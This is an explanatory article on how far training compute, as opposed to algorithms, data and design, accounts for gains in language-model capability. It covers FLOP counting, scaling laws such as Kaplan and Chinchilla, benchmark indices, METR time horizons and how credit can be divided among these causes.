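# How far compute explains AI capability, compared with algorithms, data and design

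## Compute, algorithms, data and capability: what each is and how it is measured

An AI language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Its abilities come from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. In 2019 the best models could do software tasks that take a person a few seconds, and by 2026 they could do ones that take many hours. Over the same years developers used far more computing power ("compute") for training, found better methods, and gathered more and better data. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from compute, mainly because developers changed all three at once in almost every new model.

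How far compute explains capability matters to forecasters because they can project chips, electricity and money some years ahead. They can project capability too if it follows compute, but if it depends heavily on new methods, a single good idea could change the date of any milestone. The answer also determines whether companies and countries with fewer chips than their rivals can make up the difference with better methods. It matters to legislators because some laws place duties on a developer once a training run passes a set amount of compute, and such a rule makes sense only while that amount tracks what the model can do.

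### Training a language model

Training starts with a large body of text, much of it from the web, books and computer code. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and gives each distinct token a number. The model is a long chain of arithmetic, mostly multiplications by large tables of numbers. The numbers in these tables are called parameters, and they start out random. The layout of the chain is called the architecture. Nearly all current language models use some version of the transformer, a 2017 design in which the calculation for each token draws on the tokens before it.

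For each position in the text, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and works out, for each parameter, which small change would have made the right token more probable. A rule called the optimizer uses this information to adjust the parameters. The cycle repeats on the next batch of text, over trillions of tokens in a large modern run.

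This long first stage of training on general data is called pre-training. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is awkward to use. In post-training, developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the optimizer makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

In this literature, "algorithms" means the architecture, the optimizer and the rest of the training method. "Data" means the text and tasks, including their amount and quality. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second. Inference compute is the number of operations the trained model uses each time it answers.

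### Counting the operations

For pre-training, a short rule gives the total to a good approximation:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is training compute in FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the program multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which is 2 operations. The backward pass takes 4 more because it does two calculations of that size, one to find how the parameter should change and one to pass the error down to the layer below.

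GPT-3, the model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. So

$$C \approx 6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP.}$$

The rule leaves out some computation in the transformer that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, $N$ must be the number of parameters that act on a token, which can be a small fraction of the advertised size.

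The formula also blurs the line between the inputs, because $D$ is part of $C$. Doubling the number of tokens without changing the model doubles the compute. So when researchers treat data as a cause separate from compute, they mostly mean the quality of the text or the choice of which text to use. How to split a given budget between a bigger model and more tokens is a question of method, but it appears in the formula only as two numbers.

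### How fast training compute has grown

*Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models (the most capable at their date of release) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, as of November 2026. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and the total rise among the five largest models is about 10,000-fold. For AI models of every kind since 2010, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4 times a year, mostly from higher spending. Spending also accounts for much of the recent growth. Training costs have risen by a factor of about 3.5 a year, while the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by a factor of about 1.5 a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give roughly fivefold annual growth in compute.

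Epoch AI's 90% interval for the fivefold figure is four to six. Because growth compounds, the gap between those rates becomes large within a few years. Over six years, fourfold annual growth gives a total increase by a factor of about 4,000, and sixfold growth gives a factor of about 47,000.

Estimates for single models are less certain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models, so outsiders have to estimate the compute. If they know the hardware, they can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed that the run achieved. For example, 100,000 chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, running for 90 days at 40% of that peak, would perform about $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. For a closed model,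 every one of those factors may be a guess. The largest run with a known estimate in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, some 1,600 times GPT-3's training compute. There may have been larger runs with too little public information to make an estimate.

According to Stanford HAI, when information about both the hardware and the model is missing, Epoch AI infers a model's compute from that of models with similar benchmark scores. This is reasonable for filling gaps in a chart, but anyone testing whether compute explains capability has to exclude these estimates, because they already assume that models with similar scores used similar compute.

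### Loss on held-out text

Capability is harder to pin down than compute. The simplest measure uses text that the developers kept out of training. The model gives a probability to each token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%. At a loss of 1.9, the probability is about 15%.

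Loss registers even tiny improvements, and it falls smoothly enough as compute grows that researchers can fit formulas, called scaling laws, to it. But it doesn't directly measure the abilities people care about. From a drop of 0.1 alone, researchers can't tell whether a model has become much better at finding bugs in a program or hardly better at all. Losses also can't be compared between models that split text into tokens differently, unless they are converted to a common unit. And post-training can make a model much more useful while making it slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text.

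### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. It comes closer to what people want to know, but each benchmark can distinguish between models only within a narrow range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of tests that are too hard or too easy to do this. OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both score very highly on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading.

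A benchmark is saturated when nearly all frontier models score close to the maximum, which now often happens within months of its release. Scores plotted against time or the logarithm of compute tend to follow an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. The ends need not be at 0% and 100%, because guessing gets 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key can keep a perfect model below full marks.

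This makes a single benchmark unreliable evidence for a causal claim. Successive tenfold increases in compute may appear to have no effect, then a large effect, then none again, even though the way compute acts on the model has not changed.

### One scale from many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues deal with saturation by stitching benchmarks together. Their model gives each AI system $m$ one capability number $C_m$ (no relation to the $C$ for compute), and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

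$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability around that point. The approach comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams.

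The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark still end up on one scale, because other models were tested on both of their benchmarks. Only relative positions are meaningful, since adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The fit does not use release dates or compute, which makes the scale much better for studying what compute explains than one with a compute trend already built in.

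The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the version that Epoch AI keeps up to date. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes fitting the same equation with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each model. The scale is set by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The first "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way.

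One of the index's two main assumptions is that a single number can represent capability, which Ho and colleagues say is untrue but adopt for simplicity. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on a visual one, where Gemini models did better than predicted. The ranking of frontier models also depends on the task. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

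The other assumption is that the scale is linear, which Epoch AI takes to mean that going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. In the model, each extra point adds the same amount, $\alpha_b$, to the log-odds of success on benchmark $b$, but only because the fit uses a particular S-curve. A differently shaped curve could put the models in the same order with different gaps between them. Claims about how much compute explains depend on these gaps, which are less reliable than the ranking.

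### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, ties capability to something outside the benchmarks: how long a task takes a person. In the original study, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They based most of the task lengths on more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals. Then they ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted, for each model,

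$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task. When $t = h$ the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. It went from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, and doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. Horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter but grew at much the same pace.

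METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, based on how long a human would take. That human is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project. People often misread the horizon as the time an AI can work on its own. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

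The estimated growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in those times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. In a March note on its own assumptions, METR (2026) guessed that correcting for noisy task lengths might cut frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any cut between zero and 60%.

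AI ability can improve unevenly even when the time horizon doubles at a steady rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In their fit, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

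The choice of tasks matters even more. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. The original suite also had too few hard tasks, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on its larger successor are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update, added longer and more open-ended work. Progress continued on tasks that a program can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

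In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. The two sets of horizons are based on different tasks, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but Kwa and colleagues had already found that models do worse on messier tasks of the same length.

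### How the measure changes the answer

Any claim about how much compute explains is subject to the flaws of the measure used, and these can change the result substantially. If ten times more compute lifted a model from 140 to 150 on the ECI, and a new training method then lifted it to 160, the two would contribute equally on that index. These steps are invented, but the index's own equation converts them into benchmark scores. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steep slope of 0.21, the model would go from about 25% to 72% and then to 96%. On WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark of the same difficulty but with a slope of only 0.08, it would go from 39% to 59% and then to 76%. A researcher who divided the credit by ARC-AGI points would give compute two thirds of it, while one who used WeirdML would give it a little over half. On a benchmark that the model had already saturated at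 140, there would be no gain to divide.

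## How capability rises with compute when the method stays the same

The clearest evidence that compute matters comes from experiments that vary only compute. Researchers train a series of models, from tiny to fairly large, with the same architecture, training method and body of text, and record the loss of each. They then fit a formula to the results, called the scaling law for that method. A better optimizer or cleaner data can't explain the improvement, because every model used the same optimizer and data.

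### The Kaplan and Chinchilla studies

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in 2020. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss followed a power law, meaning that multiplying compute by a given factor always cut the loss by the same percentage. They found $L \propto C^{-0.050}$, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on loss.

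Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. They found that the best number of parameters grew as $C^{0.73}$ and the best number of tokens as $C^{0.27}$, so a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers followed this approach, training GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG on roughly 300 billion tokens each, though MT-NLG has three times as many parameters as GPT-3.

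Two years later, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gave different advice. The team trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In the most direct of its three analyses, it trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets. Very small models lacked capacity and very large ones were trained on too little text, so the loss at each budget was lowest at a size in between. All three analyses implied that parameters and tokens should grow in nearly equal proportion as compute increases.

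DeepMind trained Chinchilla to test whether a smaller model trained on more data would perform better with the same compute. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, which used about as much compute, has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also had a newer optimizer and a slightly different tokenizer, so the change in model size and data may not account for the whole gap.

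Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the two studies disagreed because of the learning rate, which sets the size of the optimizer's adjustments. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same timetable in every run, however short. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, using over 900 training runs. They first reproduced the older result without Kaplan and colleagues' correction for batch size, and got an exponent of 0.84 for parameters. Counting the operations in the network's last layer, which the older study had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warmup, an opening phase with a reduced learning rate that had taken up much of the small models' training, lowered it to 0.60. Matching the timetable to the length of each run lowered it only to 0.57. When they instead tuned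 the optimizer's settings to each model size, they got 0.50, in agreement with Chinchilla.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found the main cause of the difference between the two studies mostly by algebra. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, which hold a large share of the parameters in small models. Leaving these tables out of the Chinchilla analysis at Kaplan's model sizes gives an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. The omission matters little in large models, but it distorted the trend among small ones, which the field then extrapolated by several orders of magnitude. Both studies agreed that compute helps. Correcting the mistake saved compute, and the saving grows with the size of the run.

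### The loss formula

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss of a model with $N$ parameters after $D$ tokens as

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because several different words could often come next. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Together, these two terms make up the reducible loss.

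The constants in the original paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of its charts and fitted the formula again. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself trained on 20. Rounding explained part of the error. The rest arose because the original team's fitting program had stopped too early, which one of that team's lead authors confirmed. The corrected law is

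$$L(N, D) = 1.817 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

To find the best split of a budget, substitute $D = C/6N$ and set the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero. The result is

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss exactly as much as 1% more tokens. Anywhere else, a developer could improve the model for free by moving compute from one to the other. Solving for each quantity gives

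$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} \approx C^{0.51}, \qquad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)} \approx C^{0.49}$$

The best parameter count and the best amount of training text both grow roughly as the square root of compute, so with a hundred times the compute, the best model has about ten times the parameters and trains on about ten times the text. With the corrected constants, the best ratio is again about 20 tokens per parameter. The formula adds the irreducible loss, the loss from limited model size and the loss from limited text, which gives 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974 for Chinchilla and 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 = 2.000 for Gopher. Most of Gopher's reducible loss comes from too little text.

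That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it ignores the cost of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train small models on far more text to make them cheap to use. Meta trained Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. By the corrected formula, a larger model could have reached the same loss with about a fifth of the training compute, although this extrapolates far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula. Even with a fixed method, two models with the same training compute can have quite different losses.

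### The exponent, and the price of halving the loss

If a developer always splits compute in the best way, the two reducible terms combine into a single power law:

$$L - E \propto C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Halving the reducible loss takes $2^{1/\gamma}$ times as much compute, which is about 100 times as much when the exponent $\gamma$ is 0.15. If compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier models, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years.

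The compute needed for a given improvement is very sensitive to the scaling exponent, and published exponents differ. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the exponent themselves and compared their result with earlier ones.

| Fit | Exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | about 50 times |
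| Hoffmann and colleagues, original constants | 0.154 | about 90 times |
| Porian and colleagues | 0.092 to 0.106 | about 700 to 1,900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |

Gundlach and colleagues used the same tokenizer as Porian and colleagues, with slightly different data, and got nearly the same exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues used a different tokenizer and different data. Most theoretical work attributes the exponent to the data. Text contains some very common patterns and a vast number of rare ones. A model learns the common patterns early, and each further cut in loss depends on rarer ones, which take more text to encounter and more parameters to store. The faster the remaining patterns get rarer, the more compute the next improvement requires.

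The estimate of $E$ also matters, because nobody can observe it directly. Kaplan and colleagues left it out, so their exponent of 0.050 describes the total loss. When Pearce and Song fitted that simpler formula to small models simulated from the Chinchilla law, they got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069, much closer to Kaplan's figure than to Chinchilla's. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws* that the choice of equation, training set-up and fitting method can each change a study's conclusions. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that the relationship between compute and loss found in one study will hold in another.

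Within one set-up, though, the curves extrapolate very well. In 2026 the open-research project Marin published a forecast for its largest model before the result was known. According to the model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a smaller model from the same series, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run itself. The 0.2% figure makes the forecast look better than it was, because the total loss consists mostly of the floor $E$. If the floor is about as high as Chinchilla's, the error was still only about 2% of the reducible part.

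### Why a smooth loss gives uneven ability

Gopher and Chinchilla differ in loss by only about 0.026 by the formula, but their MMLU scores differ by more than seven points. On other tests, a much larger fall in loss does not change the score.

One reason is that many tasks require a long series of correct steps. Interconnects' *metaphors for what scaling may solve* gives the example of a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time and so completes a 1,000-step task in 36.8% of attempts. If it got each step right 99.99% of the time, it would complete the task in 90% of attempts.

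Scoring rules can also hide gradual progress and make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a model gives the right option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 10%, and a larger model gives it 24%. If both give a wrong option 30%, both score zero on that question. In Marin's series, scores stayed near chance below about $10^{21}$ FLOP, while the probabilities of correct answers improved smoothly.

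Some jumps in capability are not artefacts of scoring. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) cites research on both sides, including evidence that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a certain level. Average loss is also an imprecise measure of capability. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging over all tokens hides useful information and that no simple curve fits every task. In a worked solution to a mathematics problem, for example, most tokens are routine wording, so two models with equal average loss can differ on the few tokens that decide the answer.

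### Predicting benchmark scores from compute

Krajewski and colleagues, working at Apple, tried to skip loss altogether and predict accuracy $Q$ directly from compute:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

They fitted this to runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, all with 20 tokens per parameter, and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across twelve benchmarks the average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school-level mathematics problems. These are good forecasts, but for runs not much larger than those used in the fit. The fit also excluded runs that scored within 5 points of guessing, so it describes how an ability grows once it has appeared and cannot be used to predict when a new one will appear.

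*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) is much less encouraging. It pooled existing data on how benchmark scores change with scale and found predictable behaviour in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the curve completely. The two results are compatible if prediction works mainly when one team controls the data, the ratio of tokens to parameters and the scoring, as developers do for their own models. Krajewski and colleagues report that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from runs with a thousandth of the compute, though larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems.

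Outsiders face a harder task because they have to compare models from many developers. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of post-trained open models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pre-training compute. That score followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, it was 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

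They then fitted the curve to older models and tested it on newer ones. It held up on four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and the science questions in GPQA. Newer models kept beating it in mathematics, and instruction-following scores drifted from it to a lesser extent. Zhang and colleagues count only the compute used to pre-train the base model, so heavier post-training would look like an improvement at constant compute. Post-training added the most in mathematics.

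Compute was a much worse guide to the scores of models straight out of pre-training. When these models were ranked by compute, the one with more compute scored lower in 27% to 36% of neighbouring pairs, depending on the benchmark, compared with 5% or 6% for the best post-trained scores. Pre-training compute is therefore a better guide to what skilled developers can get out of a model than to how any particular model will perform. The boundary also moves when methods change, so it is weaker evidence about compute alone than a series of runs that all use the same method.

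### Diminishing returns

Every formula above shows diminishing returns. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* notes that in Kaplan's result, accuracy, measured as one divided by the loss, grows only as the twentieth root of compute. Doubling it would take about a million times the compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, no amount of compute could double Chinchilla's accuracy, because its loss of 1.97 cannot fall below 1.82.

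In an older report, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that increasing a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million would raise its pass rate on programming problems from about 65% to 75%. A billion-dollar model would reach about 80%, and a trillion-dollar model only 90%. Record pass rates were already higher than those figures when CSET wrote, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. CSET also saw early signs that growth in training compute was slowing, but Epoch AI's growth estimate, which runs to November 2026, shows no lasting slowdown.

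Scaling works, but it takes a lot of compute. Small gains in reliability do make much longer tasks possible, as people often point out in reply, but compute alone is an inefficient way to get them. If one mistake ruins a task, halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task that a model completes half the time. Suppose the error rate falls in proportion to the reducible loss, with an exponent of 0.15. Then 100 times the compute only doubles the length of the tasks, and the tenfold cut in errors in Interconnects' example would take almost five million times the compute.

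Actual progress was much faster. Compute takes about three years to grow a hundredfold. At its 2019 to 2025 pace, METR's time horizon doubles about five times in that period, or roughly 32-fold. Either errors on the steps that matter fall much faster than the average loss, or much of the gain came from better methods, better data and compute spent outside pre-training. We can't tell which from the scaling laws, because they hold those other factors fixed.

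### Hooker's case against scaling

The researcher Sara Hooker is more sceptical. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the link between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, the writer Philipp Dubach (2026) says Hooker also holds that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, not what a model can do. Dubach adds that the small models' wins are a systematic trend over two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

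Parameter counts exaggerate the contrast, because a small model can use a lot of compute. Falcon 180B trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, which by the $6ND$ rule took roughly $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, against $7 \times 10^{23}$ for Llama-3 8B. The newer model had about 1/22 of the parameters but used about a fifth of the compute. That is still a substantial reduction, and Hooker is right that no scaling law fitted to Falcon's recipe would have predicted it. But because the two models used different recipes, the comparison shows that the newer recipe gets more capability from the same compute. It doesn't show that adding compute stops helping when the recipe stays the same. Developers could apply the better recipe to larger compute budgets too.

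Hooker's point about prediction is partly right. Lourie and colleagues support it, but the forecasts from Apple and Marin show that benchmark scores can be predictable when one team controls the whole experiment.

The title is harder to reconcile with what happened in 2026. Frontier training compute kept growing, and the best score on Epoch AI's capability index had reached 166 by September, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Methods also improved over the same period, so the rise doesn't prove that the extra compute caused it. The public experiments with a fixed method also can't rule out a bend in the curve at the largest amounts of compute. Marin's largest run used $10^{23}$ FLOP, about 5,000 times less than Grok 4.

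## What it means to say compute explains a share of capability

Someone who says compute "explains" 60% of AI progress is dividing the credit for that progress among several causes. The claim can mean three different things, which people often confuse.

The claim that compute explains a share of capability can be about growth over time, for example how much of the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-5 came from extra compute. It can also be about differences between models at one time, or how far models with more compute also scored higher. Or it can be about how capable models would have become if compute had not grown.

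The share of capability that compute explains can depend heavily on the comparison. Suppose ten companies each train a model with exactly $10^{26}$ FLOP in the same year. Compute explains none of the differences between the models, because they all used the same amount. It could still explain most of their improvement over the models of five years earlier, and all ten would be much worse with a millionth of the compute.

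The share of differences that compute explains also depends on which models are in the sample. If a researcher adds a thousand tiny models to the ten large ones, compute explains a much larger share. According to *Diversity and its causes*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that the split of human differences into genetic and environmental parts likewise depends on which genes and environments are present in the population, and that people misuse the split when they infer causes from it.

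We can infer little about what would have happened otherwise from data on released models. Epoch AI points out, for example, that such data don't show how good GPT-4 would have been with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

To compare a better method with more compute, researchers ask how much extra compute would have had the same effect. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain. They start with a model trained by the old method with compute $C$, and then measure the score of a model trained with the same compute plus the improvement. Next they estimate the compute $C'$ that the old method would need to reach that higher score. The gain is $C'/C$. If $f_{\text{old}}$ and $f_{\text{new}}$ give the score that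 each method reaches with a given amount of compute, the gain $g$ satisfies

$$f_{\text{old}}(g \times C) = f_{\text{new}}(C)$$

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound on the gain from a technique. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so on those tests, learning to use tools was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

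The same improvement can produce very different compute-equivalent gains on different tests. On science and engineering benchmarks, fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text helped as much as using about 5 times the compute, but on mathematics the figure was more than 67 times. OpenAI's InstructGPT method, which trains a model on human examples and preferences, helped as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute for following instructions, but gave no gain on many other language tests. A compute-equivalent gain therefore means little without the benchmark, the old method it is compared with and the amount of compute.

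Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP with a method five times as efficient as the reference method has an effective compute of $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. (The phrase has other uses. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses it for the amount of AI research that a stock of inference compute can supply.)

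This definition works best when a better method has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor at every scale. On a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, the new method's line is then parallel to the old one. If the lines are not parallel, the gain varies with scale, so no single multiplier describes it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that algorithmic progress and training compute affect capability in the same way only if the progress does not depend on scale.

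Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a different problem. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT for 3% of its training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on, so the apparent gain of more than 30-fold is misleading. A company whose largest run was $10^{25}$ FLOP can use distillation to reproduce its existing abilities with less compute, but not to reach the abilities of a $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP model that nobody has trained.

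### Why the shares use logarithms

Suppose compute rises 1,000-fold and better software has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. The two factors multiply, so effective compute rises 10,000-fold. Logarithms turn this multiplication into a sum that can be divided into shares:

$$\log_{10} 10{,}000 = \log_{10} 1{,}000 + \log_{10} 10, \qquad 4 = 3 + 1$$

Compute gets three quarters of the credit, or 75%, and software gets 25%.

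Shares calculated from the raw factors instead would be inconsistent, because they depend on whether the growth is measured all at once or in stages. Measured all at once, compute would get 1,000 parts out of 1,010, or 99%. If the same growth happened in two equal stages, compute would rise 31.6-fold and software 3.16-fold in each, and compute's share of each stage would be 91%. The logarithmic share is 75% for each stage and for the total.

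Using the logarithm of compute also suits benchmark scores. They tend to follow an S-shaped curve, along which each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the log-odds of a right answer.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made this calculation for 2014 to 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They estimated that better pre-training methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. The base-10 logarithms of these gains are 4.3 and 6, so compute's share was 6 out of 10.3, or 58%. They caution that no pair of models in their data shows a gain near 22,000, a figure extrapolated from a yearly rate. Small changes to that rate matter a lot. If compute grows fivefold a year, its share is 59% when software efficiency triples each year and 41% when it rises tenfold.

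### When the causes interact

Compute's share of capability becomes hard to define when a new method makes compute more useful. In a toy case, capability is a slope multiplied by $\log_{10}$ of compute. The old method has a slope of 1 and the new one 1.5, and compute rises from $10^3$ to $10^6$.

| | Compute of $10^3$ | Compute of $10^6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 3 | 6 |
| New method | 4.5 | 9 |

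Compute's share of a capability gain can depend on the order in which the changes are counted. Suppose more compute and a better method together raise capability from 3 to 9. If compute is counted first, it raises capability from 3 to 6, which is 3 of the 6 points gained, or 50%. If the method is counted first, it raises capability from 3 to 4.5, and compute then raises it from 4.5 to 9, which is 4.5 points, or 75%.

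Compute alone would have added 3 points, and the new method alone would have added 1.5. The other 1.5 points appeared only because both changed, and the table gives no basis for dividing them between compute and the method.

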